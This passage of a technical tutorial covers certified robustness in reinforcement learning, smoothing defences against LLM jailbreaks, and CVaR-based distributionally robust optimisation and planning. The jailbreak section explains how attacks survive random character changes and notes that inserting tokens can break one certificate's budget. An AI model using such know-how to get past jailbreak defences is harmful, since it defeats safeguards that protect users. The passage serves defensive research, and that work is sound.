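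Policy smoothing's proof, by contrast, covers linked attacks, because it allows the attacker to arrange the changes in any pattern. Only their combined length matters, which is 0.65 for the four changes above. But a drift that continues long enough will exceed any fixed budget.

Certificates can also cover more than the average reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound

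$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $R$ is the total reward. For small $\beta$ this is roughly the average minus $|\beta|/2$ times the variance, so it penalises unreliable agents. The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average reward directly by optimisation. In experiments, moderately risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, particularly for large attack budgets, but too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered it again.

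Li and colleagues assume in their proof that the attacker changes only the first observation, so the proof doesn't cover a sustained attack. This assumption may be unnecessary for L2 budgets, because the policy smoothing proof turns an attack on many observations into a change to the first.

### Voting over altered prompts

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has no values between "cat" and "car", so Gaussian noise can't be added directly to a word, and smoothing a prompt requires another kind of random change.

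SmoothLLM, one of the defences in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), changes characters in the prompt to protect a model against jailbreaks.

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly replace a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Use a separate classifier, the judge, to label each response as a successful jailbreak or not.
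4. Return a response that agrees with the majority of the labels.

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile the jailbreak is. The original proof assumes that the text an attacker adds to a harmful request stops working whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. The rest of the proof calculates the probability that random replacements change that many. If an attacker added 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, replacing 24 of the 240 at random changes at least six of the added ones 97.8% of the time. If $k = 6$, a single altered copy of the prompt therefore defeats the jailbreak with at least that probability, and a majority vote over several copies is more reliable still.

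Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption in November 2025 and concluded that it rarely holds in practice. They used 500 harmful requests, two published attacks and two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, with replacements scattered through the text, the rate after $k$ changes was roughly

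$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

This is 4.4% for six changes and levels off at 1.3%. When the replaced characters formed one continuous block, the fitted curve levelled off at 4.3%.

Their new assumption allows for such exceptions. Once at least $k$ of the added characters have changed, the jailbreak may still work, but with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the defence replaces $r$ of a prompt's $n$ characters, $a$ of which the attacker added, and let $X$ be the number of added characters among those replaced. A single copy then defeats the jailbreak with probability at least

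$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k), \qquad \text{where } \Pr(X=i) = \binom{a}{i}\binom{n-a}{r-i}\Big/\binom{n}{r}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $k = 6$, the example gives 92.9%. A majority of three copies then succeeds at least 98.6% of the time, and ten copies raise this above 99.99%.

That last figure is reliable only if the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is. The assumption applies to each jailbreak, but the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose one jailbreak in 20 survives every alteration and the other 19 never do. The average is still 5%, but extra copies don't help against the one that survives, so the defence's success rate stays at about 95% however many it uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes, and they caution that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models.

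### Two certificates from 2026

Random typing errors can confuse the model as well as the attacker. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, therefore repair each altered copy before the model reads it, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it. This resembles denoised smoothing for images. They prove that the majority refuses a harmful request with probability at least $1-\tau$ if the model refuses a single copy with probability at least

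$$\frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\tau}}.$$

For $\tau = 5\%$, this means 89% with ten copies and 62% with 100. (An exact calculation lowers the figure for ten copies to about 70%.) The theorem assumes a tendency to refuse and shows how voting strengthens it. Someone has to measure that tendency for each jailbreak, and it may differ for a new one.

Lin and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that the probability of refusal rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt they alter. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and doesn't ensure that it rises, so this is a further assumption about the jailbreak. In their experiments, the method outperformed five other defences at both refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones, and it also performed well against attacks adapted to it.

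A certificate can avoid assumptions about fragility by limiting how many tokens the attacker changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide most of the user's tokens at random, let the model judge the request from the $k$ that remain, and take a vote over many such selections. If the attacker has replaced $R$ of the $n$ tokens, a selection contains none of them with probability

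$$P_0 = \binom{n-R}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

On those selections the model receives the same input as it would without the attack, so the attack can change each answer's vote share by at most $1-P_0$. The winner can lose that much and the runner-up can gain it, so the attack cannot change the decision if the winner leads by more than $2(1-P_0)$.

The condition printed in the paper, a lead of more than $1-2P_0$, is too weak. Suppose the model sees ten tokens out of 100 and refuses the request every time. The printed condition would certify the refusal even if an attacker replaced 90 of the tokens, although only one possible selection of ten would avoid all the replaced ones. Under the corrected condition, a unanimous vote certifies the refusal against at most six replaced tokens. If the model sees half of the prompt, a unanimous vote can't certify the refusal against even one.

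A model judges poorly when it sees so little of a prompt, so Cheng and colleagues also train it on prompts with hidden tokens, just as the base classifier for images is trained on noisy pictures. On Llama 3, the complete defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. These measurements don't depend on the faulty condition, but they cover only the attacks tested. As with images, a certified decision can still be wrong, so the model must already refuse the original request. The count also assumes that the attacker replaces tokens in place. Inserting a single token shifts all those after it, which can use up a budget of six at once.

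## What does CVaR measure, and which distribution shifts does it cover?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) can be computed either as an average of the worst outcomes or as a worst case over distributions. It therefore covers shifts that alter probabilities, whereas noise certificates cover altered inputs.

### Value-at-risk and the average beyond it

Suppose a delivery robot's trip is equally likely to take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The average is 10 minutes, but a planner may care more about the slow trips. One measure of these is value-at-risk (VaR). VaR at level α is the lowest time that a trip exceeds with probability at most α. Two of the ten times are longer than 10 minutes, so the VaR at level 20% is 10 minutes.

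This number is the same however slow those two trips are. If the longest took 300 minutes instead of 30, the VaR at level 20% would still be 10. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At level 20%, it is the average of 20 and 30, which is 25 minutes. With the 300-minute trip, it would be 160 minutes.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) covers continuous losses, where the worst fraction is always well defined. Their 2002 article, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, also covers discrete losses, where CVaR may have to count part of an outcome. For example, the worst quarter of the ten trips is the two longest and half of the 10-minute one, so the CVaR at level 25% is (30 + 20 + 5)/2.5 = 22 minutes.

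| Level α | VaR (minutes) | CVaR (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 14.8 |
| 25% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 |
| 19% | 20 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 20 | 30 |

When α falls from 20% to 19%, the VaR doubles while the CVaR hardly changes. A planner using VaR could reach a different decision because of a trivial change in α.

VaR can also penalise diversification, as Rockafellar and Uryasev point out. At the 5% level, a loan with a 4% chance of losing 100 has a VaR of 0. With two such independent loans, the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. The CVaR of a portfolio never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. In this example, it is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

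### A formula to minimise

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise, because the worst outcomes change with the decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty with the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $C$ is the random cost. (They write the level as the share of good outcomes, so their 0.95 is 5% here.)

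To see why it works, raise η by one minute. The first term grows by 1, and the second shrinks by about $\Pr(C>\eta)/\alpha$. The change is worthwhile as long as the probability of exceeding η is above α, so the minimum lies at the VaR. For the ten trips and α = 20%, setting η = 10 gives

$$10 + 5\times(0.1\times 10 + 0.1\times 20) = 25.$$

Setting η = 7 gives 26.5, and η = 25 gives 27.5. Any η from 10 to 20 gives 25, and the VaR is the lowest η in that range, 10.

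*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, interprets η as money that a firm sets aside in advance. Each unit of cost beyond this reserve counts 1/α times as much as a unit in the reserve, and CVaR is the lowest expected total over all choices of reserve. In the survey's example, one cost is spread evenly between −1.5 and 1 and another between −8 and 2, where a negative cost is income. The second has the lower average, at −3 against −0.25, but the first has the lower CVaR at α = 20%, at 0.75 against 1.

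Because the formula is itself a minimum, a solver can look for the best decision and the best η together. With $N$ equally likely scenarios and a cost $c_k(x)$ in scenario $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{x,\,\eta,\,u}\;\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{k=1}^N u_k, \qquad u_k \ge c_k(x)-\eta,\quad u_k\ge 0.$$

If the costs are linear in $x$, this is a linear programme. Rockafellar and Uryasev used it to divide money among a stock index, government bonds and shares in small companies. They assumed normally distributed returns. The portfolio with the lowest CVaR then also has the lowest variance, so they could check their method against the established one of minimising variance.

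### The same number as a worst case

So far the probabilities have been fixed. Now suppose that outcome $i$ has nominal probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$, and that an adversary can replace the $p_i$ with other probabilities $q_i$, as long as no likelihood ratio $q_i/p_i$ exceeds 1/α. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_ic_i \;:\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1\Big\}.$$

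This is the dual form. The proof is short.

1. For any η and any allowed $q$,

$$\sum_i q_ic_i = \eta + \sum_i q_i(c_i-\eta) \le \eta + \sum_i q_i\max(c_i-\eta,0) \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(c_i-\eta,0).$$

2. The right-hand side is the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its minimum over η is the CVaR, so the adversary can't do better than that.
3. The adversary can reach this limit by raising the worst outcome's probability to $p_i/\alpha$, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The expected cost is then the average over the worst fraction α.

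For the ten trips and α = 20%, the ratio is capped at 5. The adversary raises the probabilities of the 20-minute and 30-minute trips from 0.1 to 0.5 each, so the expected time is 25 minutes. When the robot chose earlier among the boulevard, the park path and the back streets, the ratio was capped at 2, so it was comparing their CVaR at level 50%.

The survey illustrates the dual form with two decision makers who always agree. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he compares CVaRs. Ms. Ambiguous cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes the worst average under a cap on the ratio.

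### Which groups does the cap cover?

A shift can leave only one group in the data. If the group's original share was $s$, each member becomes $1/s$ times as likely, which is within the cap when $s$ is at least α. So the average loss in any group with a share of at least α is at most the CVaR at level α. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, or even that it exists.

The cap also covers partial shifts. In the earlier example, the model's errors all fall on 1% of patients. If that group grows to 30% of patients, its members become 30 times as likely, so α has to be 1/30 or less to cover this shift. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at level 1/30 is 0.01 × 30 = 30%, which matches the fall in accuracy to 70%.

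The guarantee weakens gradually for groups smaller than $\alpha$. If losses are never negative, the average loss in a group of share $s<\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/s$ times the CVaR. With $\alpha = 20\%$, a group with a 5% share could have an average loss of up to four times the CVaR.

The bound can be far above the loss of any real group, because the worst fraction α may contain people with high losses from every group. If a classifier is wrong for 10% of people in every group, its CVaR at level 20% is 50%. The bound is close only when losses differ mainly between groups rather than within them.

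CVaR never covers events with a nominal probability of zero, since zero divided by any α is zero. In training, the nominal model is usually the list of recorded examples, each with probability $1/N$, and the adversary can only change their weights. It can't produce slides with a new hospital's stain unless the data already includes some. It also can't alter pixels, so a low CVaR over the training images gives no protection against an attacker who changes them.

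### The link with the budget Γ

The protection function of a budgeted plan is a multiple of a CVaR. For $n$ damages $d_1,\dots,d_n\ge 0$ and $0<\Gamma\le n$, give each damage a weight of $1/n$. Then

$$\max_z\Big\{\sum_j d_jz_j : \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma,\; 0\le z_j\le 1\Big\} = \Gamma\times\mathrm{CVaR}_{\Gamma/n}(d).$$

The proof starts from the dual form at level α = Γ/n, where the cap on each $q_j$ is $(1/n)/(\Gamma/n) = 1/\Gamma$. Let $z_j = \Gamma q_j$. Each $z_j$ then lies between 0 and 1, the $z_j$ add up to Γ, and $\Gamma\sum_j q_jd_j = \sum_j z_jd_j$. The only difference is that the budget also allows the $z_j$ to add up to less than Γ. Since no damage is negative, a smaller total never gives a larger maximum, so the two maxima are equal.

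For the robot's four streets, with damages of 4, 3, 2 and 1 watt-hours:

| Budget Γ | Level Γ/4 | CVaR | Γ × CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2 | 8 |

These are the same reserves as those from the adversary's greedy allocation of its budget. The minimisation formulas also match, with λ, the dual variable on the budget, corresponding to η. The linear programme for a budgeted constraint is therefore Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula multiplied by Γ.

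The identity connects the two calculations, but they apply to different situations. All four streets affect the same trip, and the weights of 1/4 are only a way to take an average. In the CVaR of a trip's duration, the ten durations are alternatives, only one of which happens. A budget of 2 therefore means that the reserve is twice the average of the worst half of the damages, not that the plan fails half the time.

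### Training on the largest losses

To train a classifier on CVaR, one replaces the cost of a trip with the loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ on training example $i$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta,\,0\big).$$

Examples with a loss below η don't affect the gradient, and all others have equal weight. For large datasets, developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch by averaging the gradients of the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. *PERO* (2026), on adapting foundation models to classify encrypted internet traffic, describes a method of this kind.

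The batch estimate is biased, because a small batch often contains none of the worst cases. For the ten trips at level 20%, the CVaR of a batch of five is its longest trip, which averages 20.3 minutes over many random batches, while the true CVaR is 25. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that for a batch of $n$ examples, this gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. They also gave an algorithm for convex losses that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best CVaR using a number of gradients proportional to $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but protecting groups of 1% takes about ten times as many gradients as protecting groups of 10%.

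In their experiments, they trained linear classifiers on features from existing networks, using CVaR and two objectives based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. Batches of 50 to 5,000 examples needed 9 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. Robust training reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, with little or no harm to the average, but accuracy on that subgroup rose only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about 4 percentage points and average accuracy fell by about 1.

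Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had applied the idea to a problem that grows over time. If a speech recogniser works badly for a minority, those users leave, the next model has less data about them, and it works even worse. They guarded against this with a χ² ball, the set of all distributions within a fixed χ² divergence of the data. Their method is more cautious than CVaR. When the smallest group makes up 20% of the data, they use a radius of 16, although that group and the farthest distribution that CVaR at level 20% allows are both at a divergence of only 4.

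The first simulation had two groups that started at equal size, and members left in proportion to the errors they experienced. With ordinary training, one group shrank by chance, and in most runs its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. With robust training, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They then trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. 1,000 online workers used the systems to retype tweets in one of the dialects and gave feedback. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%, while results for the majority were slightly worse. The researchers only simulated users leaving and joining, based on the feedback, so the long-run effect depends on their model of how users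 behave. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued slang completions more than the training loss reflected, which may explain part of the gain.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

The gains in the digit experiment appeared mainly in the loss and much less in accuracy. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had given a reason to expect this. Count each error as 1 and each right answer as 0, and let $e$ be the error rate. The adversary multiplies the probability of every error by 1/α until only errors are left, so

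$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big(\frac{e}{\alpha},\,1\Big).$$

At level 20%, two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 8% have CVaRs of 25% and 40%. Their order never changes, so the one with the lower average error also has the lower CVaR. Hu and colleagues proved the same for a family of uncertainty sets that limit the divergence from the training distribution.

The formula also doesn't account for how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong 5% of the time. One makes all its errors in a group that makes up 10% of the data, so it is wrong half the time in that group. The other spreads its errors evenly across groups. Both have a CVaR of 50% at level 10%, which matches the first classifier's error rate in that group but is ten times the second classifier's error rate in every group.

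In practice, developers train with a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on the classifier's confidence. Robust training can then give a different result, but Hu and colleagues showed that it may not. They proved that, for binary classification, the solution of robust training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more weight on large errors. For CVaR, this loss is $\max(\ell-\eta,0)$ with η at its final value. As long as η is below 0.69, the logistic loss when the classifier favours neither class, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data still learns the best classifier for the training distribution.

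The argument is weaker for restricted models, such as Levy and colleagues' linear classifiers, which can't give every input its best answer. These models have to do worse on some inputs to do better on others, and CVaR can change which inputs they do worse on. The argument also doesn't rule out gains in regression, where the training loss is usually the one that matters in use. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) introduces a method that combines CVaR with anchor regression, which trains a model to handle shifts in the directions in which observed background variables already move the data.

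For classifiers, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary by assuming that the shift has a particular structure. For example, an adversary who can change only the weights of whole groups can't single out the misclassified examples for extra weight. This requires knowing the groups, which CVaR was meant to avoid.

### Outliers and perfect fits

A wrong label usually produces a large loss, so training on the largest losses gives mislabelled examples extra weight. At level 10%, an example in the tail counts ten times as much as in ordinary training. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up a fifth of the worst 10%.

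In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 cases, using ordinary training, CVaR and the χ² method separately, and measured accuracy overall and for the worst of four groups defined by race and sex. Both robust methods did worse than ordinary training on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down throughout training even though their training and test losses fell steadily.

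Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training cases with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. The robust methods were stable and accurate on the remaining cases. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training performed only slightly worse, while the performance of the robust methods fell much more. The label-flipping result is clearer evidence, because removing the cases with the highest loss may also remove difficult but genuine ones.

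Zhai and colleagues' method, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or the χ² method to the rest. For the ten trips with ε = 10% and α = 20%, it drops the 30-minute trip. The worst fifth of the other nine is 1.8 trips, so it includes the 20-minute trip and 0.8 of the 10-minute trip, which average 15.6 minutes. On COMPAS, DORO was more accurate and more stable than the robust methods without the discarding step, and Zhai and colleagues report similar improvements on larger datasets of photographs and online comments.

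The method relies on the discarded cases being mistakes. But a small minority that the model serves very badly also produces the highest losses, and discarding those cases removes the protection that CVaR was meant to give. Hashimoto and colleagues had already raised this conflict as an open question, and it remains a research topic. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses deliberate corruption of the training data.

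Large networks pose a different problem because they can fit every training example almost perfectly, and if all the training losses are zero, so is their CVaR at every level. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports the same problem for group training, which minimises the average loss of the worst group in a known list. The networks still failed on some groups, but only on new data, which reweighting the training examples did not directly affect. The paper therefore stresses regularisation.

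The weights provably make no difference for a linear model with a squared loss, more parameters than training examples, and linearly independent inputs $x_i$, if training starts at $\theta=0$.

1. Every gradient step adds a weighted combination of the $x_i$ to $\theta$, so $\theta$ always has the form $\sum_i a_ix_i$.
2. Exactly one vector of this form fits every training example.
3. Any method of weighting the examples that brings all the losses to zero must therefore end at that vector, and all such methods make the same predictions on new inputs.

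Deep networks aren't linear, so the weights may still matter for them, especially if training stops early. Developers who adapt a foundation model by training only a small last layer may be closer to Levy and colleagues' setting, where the model couldn't fit all the training data and the choice of weights had an effect.

### A worst fraction for each image

CVaR can also apply to random changes of a single input. Choose a distribution of changes δ, such as small random noise, and compute the CVaR of the loss over those changes. Training then minimises the average over all images:

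$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{with the CVaR taken over } \delta.$$

Robey proposes this as a middle course between training with noise and adversarial training. At α = 1, the objective is the average loss over noisy copies, which is noise augmentation. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst loss over all the changes that the distribution can produce. (Robey numbers the levels the other way round.)

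Robey originally aimed to minimise VaR, the loss exceeded on at most a small fraction of the random changes. VaR is hard to minimise for a deep network, so Robey minimises CVaR instead, which is never smaller than VaR. If an image has a CVaR of 0.3 at level 5%, its loss averages 0.3 over the worst 5% of changes and is at most 0.3 on the rest. Some changes in the worst 5% may still produce much larger losses.

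An attacker needs only one perturbation that causes a high loss. In the earlier example of a network whose output changes only beyond $4\sigma$ in one direction, Gaussian noise crosses that threshold about three times in 100,000. If the loss is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the average loss is 0.00003 and the CVaR at level 1% is still only 0.003. The level α would have to be about 0.00003 for the CVaR to reach 1, and training would need tens of thousands of noisy copies of each image to find one that changes the output. Adversarial training takes less computation to prepare for such changes because gradient attacks search for them directly.

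## Is a CVaR-optimal plan robust, and can it be computed?

Static CVaR is the CVaR of a trip's total cost over all its steps, and a planner can minimise it. By the dual form, it equals the worst average cost when an adversary can make any complete trip at most 1/α times as likely. But a planner's model describes single steps, such as the chance that a bridge is up, so its errors are about single steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) connected static CVaR to these single-step errors.

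### A budget that multiplies along the path

Take a fixed policy. The probability of a path through the states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ is the product of its transition probabilities. Suppose an adversary multiplies the probability of step $t$ by $\delta_t$, and the probabilities of all possible next states still add up to 1. Chow and colleagues give this adversary one budget η for the whole path:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \eta \quad\text{for every path.}$$

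Their result is that the highest expected cost it can cause is a CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C) = \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\delta[C].$$

The proof has two halves.

1. The product of the factors is the likelihood ratio of the path. An adversary within the budget therefore respects the cap in the dual form and can't exceed the CVaR.
2. The dual form also supplies a worst distribution over complete paths. Let $\delta_t$ be the probability of the next state under that distribution, given everything that has happened so far, divided by its nominal probability. Multiplying these factors along a path gives back the path's likelihood ratio, which is at most η.

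So the policy with the lowest CVaR at level α also has the lowest worst-case expected cost for a budget of 1/α. At α = 5% the budget is 20. An adversary that raises the probability of every step in a 100-step path equally can multiply each by $20^{1/100}$, an increase of about 3%. It could instead make four steps twice as likely, since $2^4 = 16$, but not five. At the two drawbridges, heavy traffic makes a raised bridge five times as likely at the first canal and seven times as likely at the second. A budget of 20 covers either change but not both, because their product is 35.

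For a fixed α, CVaR protects against smaller per-step errors as the episode gets longer. Suppose the cost is the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses. The CVaR at level 5% is about 60, the average for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For 10,000 tosses, the CVaR is about 5,100, the average for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A lasting error of any fixed size per step will therefore exceed what CVaR allows for if the episode is long enough.

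### Three tosses and an adversary with memory

One can check the result by hand with three tosses. Half of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. One of these four has three heads and the other three have two, so the CVaR at level 50% is (3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25, compared with an average of 1.5 over all eight.

The budget is 2. To reach 2.25, the adversary has to double the probability of each of those four sequences to 1/4 and give the rest probability zero. This determines what it does at every toss.

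| Tosses so far | Adversary's chance of heads next |
|---|---|
| none | 75% |
| heads | 67% |
| tails | 100% |
| heads, heads | 50% |
| heads, tails | 100% |
| tails, heads | 100% |

The coin must be fair after two heads but certain to land heads after tails and then heads. An adversary that sees only the latest toss can't tell these two cases apart, and the highest average it can cause is 2.125.

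Chow and colleagues define each factor as depending only on the present state and the next one, but in their proof the likelihood ratio can be any function of the whole path. The equality therefore needs an adversary with memory, or states that record enough of the past. In the example, the number of heads so far is enough. More generally, the state and the cost so far are enough, because the worst distribution can give all paths with the same total cost the same likelihood ratio. If real errors depend only on the present state, the CVaR is still an upper limit on the expected cost, but it may be slightly too high.

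Applying CVaR afresh at every step gives a different answer. At level 50%, the adversary may double the probability of heads on each toss, so all three tosses land heads and the value is 3. On a trip of 100 steps at level 5%, the adversary could make outcomes up to 20 times as likely at every step, with no limit shared across steps. Chow and colleagues cite a proof by Osogami that this step-by-step version matches a robust MDP with a rectangular set. Ordinary dynamic programming solves it. But Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that its policies are often overcautious and harder to interpret, since the number they minimise need not be the average of any worst share of trips.

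### A recursion over risk levels

The shared budget links the steps, so static CVaR corresponds to a set that is not rectangular, as Grand-Clément also presents it. Dynamic programming then has to keep track of something besides the state. Chow and colleagues chose the risk level. Let $V(s,y)$ be the lowest CVaR at level $y$ of the cost from state $s$ onwards. Leaving out discounting, they proposed

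$$V(s,y) = \min_a\Big\{ c(s,a) + \max_{\xi}\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where each likelihood ratio $\xi(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/y$, and the changed probabilities add up to 1. The calculation starts at $y=\alpha$, and every step multiplies the level by the ratio of the state that occurs. The adversary's remaining budget is $1/y$. It shrinks after an event that the adversary made likelier and grows after one that it made less likely.

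For the three tosses, $y$ starts at 0.5. The adversary raises heads from 50% to 75%, a ratio of 1.5, and lowers tails to 25%, a ratio of 0.5. After heads the level is 0.75, and the CVaR of the number of heads in the other two tosses is 4/3. After tails the level is 0.25, and the CVaR is 2. The total is

$$0.75\times\big(1+\tfrac43\big) + 0.25\times 2 = 2.25,$$

as before.

The risk level α can take any value between 0 and 1, so a computer has to work with a grid of levels and interpolate between them. Chow and colleagues proved that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer. The method was also attractive because a single computation seemed to give the best policy for every α.

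The first experiment tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move added a penalty of 1, and with 5% probability the robot moved to a random neighbouring cell instead. Hitting an obstacle added a penalty of 40 and ended the trip. With 21 risk levels, the computation took about two hours. A second experiment used 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of being moved by one cell, and ran 20 trips on each. The policy that minimised the average penalty failed on more than 120 of the 400 trips. The policy for α = 11% failed on five, and the penalty on its successful trips was only 4% higher.

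The theorem can't explain all of this gain. When an obstacle moves onto a free cell, a crash becomes possible where the original map gave it zero probability, and CVaR doesn't cover such events. The cautious policy probably did well because it left more room around every obstacle.

### When the order of choices matters

The recursion can give the wrong answer, however fine the grid. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* with an example of two states and a single decision. Their example uses rewards, but subtracting each one from 110 converts the rewards to travel times in seconds without changing how the policies compare.

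A robot is equally likely to start at junction A or junction B. From B, the trip takes 100 seconds. From A, the robot can take the main road, which takes 110 seconds, or a shortcut, which takes 160 seconds with 40% probability and 10 seconds otherwise. The aim is to minimise the CVaR at level 50%.

If the robot takes the main road, the worst half of its trips are those from A, so the CVaR is 110. If it takes the shortcut, 20% of all trips take 160 seconds, and trips from B at 100 seconds fill the remaining 30% of the worst half. The CVaR is then

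$$\frac{0.2\times160 + 0.3\times100}{0.5} = 124.$$

The main road is best, with a value of 110.

In the recursion, the adversary first chooses the probability $q$ of starting at A. The nominal probability is 0.5 and the budget is 2, so $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The risk level at A becomes $0.5\times q/0.5 = q$. The table shows the expected time for each road after the adversary has made the best use of its remaining budget.

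| Probability q of A | Main road | Shortcut | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 104 | 124 | 104 |
| 0.6 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 70 |
| Worst case over all q | 110 | 124 | 106 |

The correct calculation finds the worst case for each road and then picks the better road, which gives 110. The recursion finds the better road for each $q$ and then picks the worst $q$, which gives 106. This lets the robot see how the adversary has divided its budget before picking a road, which a real robot at junction A can't do. In general, a maximum of minimums can't exceed the corresponding minimum of maximums, so the recursion's value is either right or too optimistic.

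In this example the recursion gets the value wrong by 4 seconds, but it can also return a suboptimal policy. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, the best policy earns an average of 50 over the worst half of outcomes. The recursion gives a value of 100 and returns a policy that earns 0. They could make the gap between the two policies as large as they liked by changing the rewards, and they found such failures at every CVaR level strictly between 0 and 1.

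The recursion is correct if the policy is fixed in advance, because the calculation then involves only a maximum, which can be taken in stages, and no minimum over actions that could be put in the wrong place. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, who discovered the decomposition, claimed only this. Hau and colleagues think others missed the error because the recursion works for evaluating policies. By the time Hau and colleagues published, several other papers had built on the recursion, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

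The same approach does work for value-at-risk (VaR). When outcomes are measured as costs, the VaR formula takes a minimum over the ways to divide the risk level between the next states. The planner also takes a minimum over policies, and the order of the two minimums doesn't affect the result.

### Why no single policy serves every level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to the recursion's policies, which choose actions according to a risk level that itself depends on what the adversary does. In the example with two junctions, the policy takes the main road when the risk level at A is below 0.6 and the shortcut when it is above. The recursion arrives at exactly 0.6, where the two roads tie.

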